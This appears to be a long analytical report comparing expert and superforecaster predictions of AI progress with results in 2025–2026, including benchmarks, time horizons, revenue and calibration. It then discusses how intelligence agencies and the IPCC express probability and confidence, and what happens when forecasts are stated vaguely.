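| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score by the end of 2030 | 33% | 33% |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, best score by the end of 2030 | 75% | About 87% in June 2026, on corrected problems |

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best scores AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The median expert had expected that score five years later. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, expected at least 60% by 2030.

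The experts underestimated progress, but GPT-5.2's score is a weak measure of how much. According to a note below the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The problem set also changes over time, and the forecast question counts the best score on any version, so a model can settle the question with a lucky score that it wouldn't match on the next set.

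The forecasts of the time horizon at the end of 2026 are still open. When the eighth LEAP wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best system had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast of 3 hours, 10% below the experts' median, and slightly further below the superforecasters' median of 3.5 hours. At the slowest of METR's growth rates, a 10% gain takes less than a month, so the experts' and superforecasters' medians will probably prove too low.

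The FrontierMath result is the hardest of these to interpret because the test changed. The 75% forecast concerned Tiers 1–3, the main set of problems, and excluded the most difficult ones, which are in Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 on 12 June 2026 and removed another five. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, notes that all models' scores then rose while their ranking stayed much the same. This suggests that correct answers to the faulty problems had been marked wrong. The blog also cites a secondary leaderboard on which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3.

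That figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, AI passed the 2030 forecast four and a half years early. Some of the gap comes from the corrections rather than better models. LEAP's panellists were forecasting scores on a test with errors in two-fifths of its problems, and they could not have known that.

Even Epoch AI, which knew the FrontierMath benchmark best, greatly underestimated how many of its problems contained errors. In autumn 2025, Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a conservative estimate. Epoch eventually found errors in 42% of the full set.

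### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, but they were not a panel of leading experts. Half expected HLMI by 2030. Their forecasts are useful because they covered some effects of AI outside benchmarks, and because many respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

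| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming issues | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
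| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters who guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified had argued that AI companies tune their models to it and that scores usually climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks both arguments are sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81%.

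Forecasts of AI's effects were less accurate than forecasts of its benchmark scores. Respondents expected far more public concern than pollsters found, and about half the revenue that the companies achieved. Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion that included an August figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The outdated starting value explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in one year, faster than the median forecast implied.

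Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though the median respondent had given that only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that models could help people without expertise create such threats.

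These results partly answer the objection that benchmarks are too narrow to test forecasters. Someone who forecasts a benchmark score can fairly be judged on it, whether or not the benchmark matters. But accuracy about scores doesn't carry over to accuracy about money, danger or public opinion, so a government would learn little about jobs or public services from a forecaster's good record of predicting RE-Bench scores.

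Few forecasts of adoption have reached their target dates. LEAP's forecast of 18% for AI-assisted work hours, for example, is for 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster compares AI capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies must work through regulations city by city. That is a plausible reason to expect slow adoption, but people with similar expectations could easily have failed to predict the jump in revenue.

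Company leaders have predicted faster progress than LEAP's experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, notes that leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The period for the earliest of those forecasts ends in December 2026, and whether the forecast was wrong will depend on what "human-level" means.

### Whether the ranges were wide enough

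The last column of the table is the most direct test of stated uncertainty. If the respondents were well calibrated, about 80% of their ranges should have contained the result. Across all seven questions, 77% did.

That is a good score, but it is based on only seven outcomes. There were 906 ranges, but all the ranges for a question were scored against the same result, so one surprise could make most of them wrong. Without the revenue question, the share would be 80%, and two more questions like it would make the group look clearly overprecise. Giving a range was optional, and only 35% to 40% of those who answered each question gave one. They may have been better than the rest at judging their uncertainty. Epoch also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which may change the share for that question.

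Forecasters' ranges for later dates look worse. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, with each answer to be given as a range that had a 90% chance of being right. None of the outcomes were known when he published the results, but he could already tell that many ranges were too narrow. For example, one question was what share of participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) shows that at most half the ranges can contain the correct answer, whatever it turns out to be.

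If one reader gives a range of 40–60% and another gives 80–95%, no result can fall in both. When ranges overlap so little that no value lies in more than half of them, at least half must miss. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, so it can't be explained by one unusual question that even calibrated forecasters might all miss. People whose 90% ranges miss at least half the time across many questions are making their ranges too narrow. Few readers answered 0–100%, which would have avoided this.

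Neither Carlini's readers nor the AI Digest's are a panel of leading experts. The two groups probably differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that forecasting further ahead makes people's ranges too narrow, but there is a good reason to expect that it does. Suppose Ines thinks the time horizon will double every four to seven months. After one year, the fast end of her range is 2.4 times the slow end. After five years, it is about 86 times the slow end. If she simply makes her one-year range five times wider to match the longer period, she gets a factor of only 12. A forecaster who is equally careful about both dates can therefore be well calibrated for next year and badly overprecise for 2030.

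### Why cautious experts give narrow ranges

Someone who says "nobody knows where this is going" and then gives a narrow range may be sincere both times. In the first statement, they are expressing all their doubts, including whether current methods will keep working and what might be invented. To give a range, they usually have to start from a number, often the latest score or the survey's starting value, and imagine how far the outcome could move from it. This makes it easy to leave out doubts with no obvious size, such as the chance of a new idea.

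A wide range can also feel like a failure to answer. A range of 0–100% on Carlini's question would have been certain to contain the result, but it would have been uninformative. People who want to be helpful may give narrower ranges, sacrificing some accuracy to appear informative. Words of caution let them sound careful without appearing less informative, and nobody can score those words for accuracy.

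How hard a question feels is also a poor guide to how uncertain a forecast should be. When the Forecasting Research Institute's interviewer asked the superforecaster whether the question about the Millennium Prize Problems was harder than others, he said it hadn't felt harder, and added that a question's difficulty "is ultimately determined by how accurate or not people were". By that standard, an expert deciding how wide a range to give needs to know how far off similar forecasts have been, not just how unsure she feels.

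LEAP's experts may have the same problem, since they disagree more than calibrated experts should. The benchmark results are consistent with this, but they compare outcomes only with the panel's median forecasts. To test each expert's own range, the institute will need to count how often outcomes fall between that expert's 25th and 75th percentiles, over many questions on different subjects.

### How forecasts have moved between surveys

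Researchers can learn something from a forecast for 2047 before that year arrives by asking again and seeing how much the answer changes. AI Impacts has now done this four times. It ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the main results.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date for full automation of labour |
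|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2022 figures are those of Grace and colleagues. Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in that year, a difference too small to matter here.

The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. In 2024 the two dates moved another 5 and 18 years earlier, which reduced the unexplained gap between them to 56 years.

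A change in question wording can't explain the revision from 2022 to 2023. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a forecast of 29 years when researchers were asked for years and 46 when they were asked for probabilities. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34. Both fell by 12 years, so opinion itself seems to have shifted. But the gap between the formats was 17 years in both surveys, which is larger than the revision. Comparing one format in 2022 with the other in 2023 would show either a fall of 29 years or a rise of five.

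Part of the 2024 change could come from who answered. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, compared with 15% the year before. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 answers. Its researchers think the sample probably has too few people from leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its list. The 2042 forecast also predates all the results of 2025 and 2026.

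The revisions support experts' reports that they have low confidence in their forecasts, since an estimate that moves 13 years in little more than a year was not firm. The revisions are weaker evidence that experts react too slowly to news. All three went in the same direction, but the first moved the estimate by only a year, and two substantial moves in the same direction could easily be chance.

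If forecasters learn nothing new, their dates should tend to move later, because each year without HLMI rules out the earliest possibilities. For example, someone who always thinks HLMI has the same chance of arriving in the next year would move her median date one year later every year. So even the nearly unchanged date between 2016 and 2022 meant that respondents had come to expect faster progress.

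Respondents' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power changed too. The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, as Portfolio reports, although no event in that time could have shown which figure was right.

Forecasts changed less on a question that LEAP put to its panellists in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. Panellists compared AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies by giving a probability to each level of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards. Electricity, the technology of a century, is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Among those who answered both times, experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters'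 average rose about twice as much as the experts', which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

Individual opinions moved more than these averages because many of the changes cancelled out. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point. The AI Impacts survey can't show whether its respondents' opinions moved in a similar way, because it reports combined dates from separate rounds and doesn't follow the same people.

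### A test for changing one's mind too much

Good evidence should change people's minds, so large revisions are not a fault in themselves. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a way to tell, even before anyone knows the outcome, whether forecasters change their probabilities more than the evidence can justify.

The test starts from the rule that, for a consistent forecaster, today's probability *p* should equal the average of the values that next month's probability *q* might take. If Ines gives an event a 30% chance today but expects to give it 40% next month, she should already have raised her estimate.

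Her uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is *p*(1 − *p*). It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Her movement is the squared change, (*q* − *p*)². Two short calculations show how they are related:

- expected movement = average of *q*² − *p*²
- expected fall in uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*) − average of *q*(1 − *q*) = average of *q*² − *p*²

Over any number of revisions, the total movement in a consistent forecaster's estimates should on average equal the total fall in her uncertainty. If her estimates move more than that, she tends to overreact to news, and if they move less, she clings to her old opinion.

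Suppose Ines gives a milestone 30%, then 60%, 40% and 70% in successive surveys. Her total movement is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.22. Her uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so she has changed her mind a great deal without becoming any surer. This could happen to a consistent forecaster if the news swung back and forth, so the test needs an average over many forecasts.

It also needs forecasts from the same people each time. Suppose Ines goes from 30% to 60% and back to 30%, while Paul goes from 60% to 30% and back to 60%. Each has moved by 0.18 with no fall in uncertainty, but a survey that reported only their average would show no movement, because it stays at 45%. If each survey samples new people, a change in who answers can look like a change of mind, which rules out the four AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey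 went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch sees this as a slight overreaction, but the people who answered before and after the announcement may also have differed in other ways.

LEAP is better suited to the test because it follows the same panellists and asks them for probabilities. Two rounds of one question are too few, since everyone was reacting to the same nine months of news. The institute would need several rounds and questions on different subjects, and it would have to allow for careless answers. If each answer varies randomly by about five percentage points, every revision adds about 0.005 of false movement. The eleven revisions over twelve monthly surveys would add about 0.055, more than a fifth of the 0.25 that a forecaster starting at 50% should move in total by the time the outcome is known.

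### The OECD scenarios a year later

The OECD's four scenarios start from what AI could do by October 2025, so we can now compare them with a year of results. The clearest comparison is the software time horizon at 50% success. The paper's figures for mid-2030 imply a trend that starts at 137 minutes in about November 2025. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026.

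| Scenario | When its trend reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Never |
| Progress slows | Mid-2027 |
| Progress continues | March 2027 |
| Progress accelerates | February 2027 |

AI reached 12 hours about a year earlier than the fastest scenario assumed. Part of this lead comes from the low starting value, since the OECD also reports 217 minutes for GPT-5. The measured result would still be about six months ahead if the scenario started from 217 minutes and METR's estimate were cut by 20% to allow for its later correction.

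The "progress stalls" scenario no longer fits software, because it assumed a plateau of four hours. AI progress could still stall, but at a level well above that of 2025. "Progress slows" remains possible for 2030 but would require a sharp slowdown, because its software figure for mid-2030 is 48 hours, only two doublings above 12 hours. Reaching the 24 days in "progress continues" would require a doubling about every nine and a half months from February 2026, which is slower than the seven months the OECD assumed.

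The evidence is not yet enough to distinguish "progress continues" from "progress accelerates". The trends for these two scenarios reach a time horizon of 12 hours only a month apart, and METR's tasks become an unreliable measure soon after that point. The scenarios differ much more in the range of abilities they describe. For example, AI in the fastest scenario also matches people at social interaction, which a time horizon for software doesn't measure.

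Mathematics also fits one of the two faster scenarios. In autumn 2025, all the models Epoch had tested had solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems between them. By June 2026, single models were scoring about 87% on Tiers 1–3, although this was on corrected problems.

ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles, gives some evidence about adaptability. An AI system has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to reach that goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. The two runs also used different effort settings, but the gap suggests that how memory is handled makes a large difference.

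In the OECD's "Forgetful AI" variant, memory and learning lag behind other abilities, but better software around a model may make up for some of its forgetfulness during a task. The test doesn't show that the model can learn over months of work, and it provides no evidence about robots. Judging by results in software, mathematics and puzzles, progress in 2026 has been at the fast end of what the OECD described, but these results don't show that the other abilities have kept pace.

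### Short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts

The 2022 tournament gives no sign that the people who were right about 2025 can also be trusted about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various long-term risks to humanity. It found correlations close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

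This finding shows that people who forecast accurately in the short term disagree about long-term questions as much as everyone else does, so identifying the best short-term forecasters won't resolve the disagreement. Their skill could still be useful for long-term questions. The 38 questions also covered many subjects besides AI, including hydrogen prices, so a person's score may be a poor measure of how well they understand AI.

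The AI Digest survey found a similar result on a question closer to the OECD's. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the slight advantage of those who expected it later could be chance. Epoch AI suggests one reason why a year of benchmark results might not show which group is right about HLMI. Two people may expect the same scores but disagree about how closely those scores relate to human-level AI.

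AI systems may soon forecast short-term events better than people do, but that would not solve this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions about economic data, conflicts and other events, and compares them with superforecasters. In July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions, and it accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for quantiles. The quantile questions could show whether AI systems give better ranges than people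 do, at least for events a few weeks or months away.

The tournament's next large set of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

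## How readers respond to forecasts stated with low confidence

An official who reads a forecast about AI rarely knows the forecaster's record. She has a sentence in a report or briefing, and the forecast's meaning can change at any step between the expert's belief and her reading of it. The expert puts the belief into words or a number, an author summarises many experts' answers, and an adviser or journalist may shorten the summary. The official then interprets the result based on what she already thinks.

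In 1961 President Kennedy asked the most senior US military officers to evaluate a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They agreed that the chance of success was about 30%. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the officers told Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were favourable. The general who wrote the phrase had expected readers to understand it as "not too good".

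### Two systems for reporting probability and confidence

US intelligence agencies now have formal rules to prevent such misunderstandings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in a 2015 directive, ICD 203, *Analytic Standards*. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

Under the directive, analysts report how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They choose a likelihood term from a fixed list, where each term stands for a range of percentages. Their confidence depends on their reasoning, the quantity and quality of their sources, and how well they understand the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

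The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a more elaborate system. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) describe it in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into a confidence level, from "very low" to "very high". There is no set formula, but confidence increases with evidence and agreement. They rate likelihood on a separate scale.

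| Likelihood term | US directive | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |

A 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. Neither set of official definitions matches ordinary usage especially well. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that readers understood the terms better with definitions based on evidence of how people interpret them than with the official ones. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret the same term differently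 when the possible consequences are worse. This could matter for AI forecasts, because one report may call both a missed benchmark and a catastrophe "unlikely".

The two systems differ most when the evidence is poor. A US analyst can give a probability and say that she has low confidence in it. IPCC authors should normally give the probability of an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

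### One AI forecast under both systems

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems is a practical example of this difference. Experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of these problems by 2040, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 30% to 81%. Suppose an author reporting this forecast at the end of 2025 had settled on a probability of 60%.

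Under the US directive, she would write that AI will "likely" reach the milestone by 2040. In a separate sentence she could say that her confidence is low, and she would have to explain why. The forecasts come from the small share of invited experts who agreed to take part, and nobody has a record of forecasting mathematics 15 years ahead. She should also

- point out the disagreement, since the middle half of the answers runs from "unlikely" to "very likely";
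- state the assumptions behind her judgement, including what counts as substantial assistance;
- describe plausible alternatives;
- name developments that would change her mind, such as AI systems settling other well-known open problems with little human help;
- explain any change from an earlier forecast.

An IPCC author would have to start with the wording. Panellists read "substantially assist" differently, and under the IPCC guidance, authors should not assign any level of confidence when a variable is ambiguous. She would leave out the 60% and instead report "low agreement", along with "limited evidence" if she judged the evidence weak, and explain what the outcome depends on. A clearer question, about AI solving a problem by itself, would remove the ambiguity. But she would still need high confidence to publish a probability, and the experts' answers would probably still differ too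 much for that.

The US system therefore gives the official a usable but fragile number, while the IPCC system gives her an accurate account of the evidence without a number. If she has to make a decision from the IPCC account, she will have to supply the number herself, and she probably knows less about the subject than the author. The US approach seems more useful for AI forecasts, provided the reasons for low confidence stay with the number.

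Under the IPCC rules, authors should also assess a finding separately from any other finding it depends on, which would improve some AI forecasts. The 2050 date for AGI is conditional on the LEAP panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, so an author would have to report the 80% chance of agreement alongside the date.

The OECD finding would need changes under either the US or the IPCC system. The OECD authors reported "low confidence" about the rate of progress without giving a likelihood, so US analysts would consider the judgement incomplete. IPCC authors would add that agreement among the interviewees was low. They would also separately assess the finding that mathematics and programming will improve sooner than robotics, which might deserve higher confidence. IPCC guidance reserves low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and asks authors to explain them carefully, as the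 OECD authors largely did.

### Problems in practice

These rules have not ended the confusion. The National Intelligence University reported in a 2019 research note, which the US government released in 2024, that agencies disagreed about how to determine a confidence level and that most assessments seemed to default to "moderate". Agencies were told not to put likelihood and confidence in one sentence because this had confused senior officials. The university doubted that the rule had helped, and asked whether the agencies should keep confidence levels at all. The IPCC has not changed its system since 2010, although critics say that authors apply it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear, according to *Confident, likely, or both*.

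The university's note gives an invented example of a nonsensical judgement, in which analysts say one country will "almost certainly" invade another but that they have low confidence in this. However, the CIA told President George W. Bush something very similar in 2007. Its analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme. They couldn't find the programme's other parts, so the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, gave Bush the judgement with low confidence.

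A forecaster can reasonably be certain while having little direct evidence, if certainty can come from background knowledge. For example, an AI researcher might be almost certain that models will keep improving next year because they have improved every year so far, and still admit that she has little evidence about the models now in training.

Readers can also mistake confidence for probability. In a 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, the CIA and FBI had high confidence, and the National Security Agency moderate confidence, that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win. The assessment had a list of terms for likelihood but used none of them for this judgment. Friedman, Baker and colleagues suggest that readers would take "high confidence" to mean more probable than "moderate confidence". If three confidence levels divide the scale from 0% to 100% equally,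 the midpoint of "low confidence" is a probability of about 17%. Someone who reads it this way could take "low confidence that progress will continue" as a forecast that it will probably stop.

### Whether numbers make readers too sure

Many analysts avoid numbers because they fear that a precise figure will make weak evidence look strong. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its staff that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*.

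Researchers recruited 407 national security officials from two advanced military education programmes, most of them US officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel. Of these, 208 read three invented cases: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to help local forces fight an insurgency. Some officials saw the probabilities in words and others saw the equivalent percentages, for example "likely" or 65%. The researchers also varied how favourable the probabilities were. The officials then rated their support for the action, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. The other 199 saw only the hostage case, in its middle version.

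Numbers did not increase support for action in any of the samples.

- In the group that read all three cases, average support was 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be chance.
- In the group that read only the hostage case, support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.
- Among 1,458 members of the American public recruited online, average support was 0.45 points lower with numbers.

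This is good evidence against the fear that numbers encourage rash decisions. It is weaker evidence that numbers make officials more cautious, because the only clear effects among officials came from the middle version of the hostage case. Their answers showed no reliable difference in the drone and aid cases.

Readers may have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%. People who saw percentages were no less confident in their decisions, so the numbers do not seem to have confused them.

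None of the cases was about AI. Each involved deciding whether to take a risky action, so caution meant waiting. In AI policy, both regulating and waiting can be risky, so someone who becomes more cautious could come to favor either one. An experiment with AI forecasts would have to include choices where acting is risky and choices where waiting is risky.

The same researchers also tested people who make estimates. Officials and members of the public answered 35 questions about foreign affairs, some with percentages and others with seven set phrases. The answers in percentages showed more overconfidence, especially among the least accurate people. The researchers had suggested in advance that this might happen because someone who is nearly sure but wants to leave room for doubt may write 95%, whereas "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%.

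Stating forecasts in numbers may help the officials who read them but lead the experts who write them to sound too certain. This fits the narrow ranges that Carlini's readers gave for AI. Training may reduce the problem. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

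### What low confidence does to a decision

Hayden's low confidence contributed to Bush's decision not to strike. Bush said that his policy on pre-emptive attacks required an imminent threat, which a low-confidence estimate could not establish. Another factor was that the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so the United States could keep watching it with little downside.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, argue that "confidence" in such cases can mean three things:

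- how reliable the evidence is, or how little the judgement depends on prior assumptions;
- how narrow the range of reasonable opinion is;
- how little the judgement is likely to change with further investigation.

An experiment in August 2016 tested whether officials' response to a forecast depends on why confidence in it is low. The participants were 223 students at the National War College, mostly serving officers and civilian security staff, who read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each case gave one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart, and described the evidence as strong or weak, the analysts' disagreement as minimal or significant, and their judgement as likely or unlikely to change with more work. The researchers assigned these descriptions at random so they could measure the effect of each.

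All three kinds of confidence affected the officials' answers even after the researchers accounted for probability. The analysts' disagreement and the chance that they would change their judgement both affected support for action, while the effect of the evidence's reliability was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). The chance of a changed judgement had twice as large an effect on the choice between acting and waiting as on any of the other three answers, which were about approval, ethics and public justification.

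This is a sensible response, because waiting is useful only if it might bring better information. In autumn 2010 President Obama asked for more evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. By spring 2011 his advisers still disagreed about the probability that bin Laden was there, with estimates that included 60% and 95%, but they had run out of feasible ways to learn more, and Obama approved the raid.

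The OECD's "low confidence" could mean that the interviewees thought the evidence about 2030 was weak, that they thought reasonable experts could disagree widely, or that they expected next year's results to change their minds. Judging by the officials in the experiment, readers would react differently to each. The reasons in the OECD paper suggest that all three apply, but an official can't tell from the summary phrase whether waiting a year would help.

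Surveys can collect stated confidence as a number, but a single number doesn't show why a forecaster is unsure. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI researchers when an AI system would first have experiences, and how confident they were in their forecasts. The median confidence among 520 researchers was 51 out of 100, and the middle half of the answers ran from 30 to 74. A score of 30 could mean that a researcher has little evidence, or that she expects to change her mind soon. Three short questions, one for each kind of confidence, would separate these meanings, and they don't seem too hard to answer. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's second experiment, 1,000 people without special expertise, recruited online, consistently distinguished the three kinds when making political forecasts.

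### What rounding a probability costs

An expert who feels unsure may prefer words to numbers because a figure such as 60% seems to claim too much. Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by being vague. They used 888,328 forecasts that a US government tournament collected between 2011 and 2015 from 1,832 people, covering 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and calculated how much its Brier score, the penalty for error, increased.

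If a well-calibrated forecaster believes *p* but reports a rounded value *r*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)². The second term is the penalty added by rounding. Ines's 60% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24 before rounding. With only two categories, "probably true" and "probably false", her forecast becomes 75% and the penalty rises by 0.0225, or about 9%. With the US directive's seven terms, it becomes 67.5%, the middle of "likely", and the penalty rises by about 2%.

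Rounding can improve the scores of very overconfident forecasters, because it pulls extreme forecasts towards the centre. In the tournament, rounding made scores worse, so the forecasters were not very overconfident. The table gives the results for the median question.

| Forecasters | Penalty before rounding | Increase with the directive's seven terms | Increase with three equal categories | Increase with two equal categories |
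|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.121 | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.100 | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases look large partly because their original penalties were so small. Suppose a superforecaster gives 98% to an event that happens. Rounding this to 83.3%, the middle of the top third of the probability scale, multiplies the penalty by about 70 but adds less than 0.03 to it.

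Unsure experts are partly right to avoid precise percentages. The difference between 60% and 63% probably means little, and seven well-defined terms preserve nearly all the information in most people's forecasts. About three-quarters of the participants' forecasts were multiples of 5%. But using only two or three categories loses information, even when the forecasters have no training. The OECD is less precise still, because it describes all four scenarios as "plausible".

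These figures probably understate how much accuracy forecasts lose when they use words instead of numbers, because the calculation assumes that a reader converts each phrase into exactly the right number. Kennedy failed to do that with "a fair chance".

The results may not fully apply to forecasts for 2030. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and none forecast several years ahead. Fine distinctions may be worth less over longer periods. No one in the tournament answered in words, so the study also doesn't show whether the same people would have judged more carefully with a list of phrases. The experiment with 35 questions suggests that some of them might have.

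Low confidence is a poor reason to withhold a number, because readers learn much less if they hear only that an expert is unsure. The expert can say that the chance is about 60%, that this estimate rests on thin evidence, and that next year's results could move it to 30% or 80%.

### How the OECD finding changed in retelling

Some readers learned of the OECD finding through the press. Pathak (2026) described the paper in *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030*, an opinion article on an Indian news site, shortly before an international AI summit in New Delhi. The article contains three versions of the finding.

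| Place in the article | What the experts had low confidence in |
|---|---|
| Line below the headline | Their ability to predict |
| First paragraph | Their ability "to predict anything with certainty" |
| Third paragraph | Their ability to predict the rate of AI progress by 2030 and beyond |

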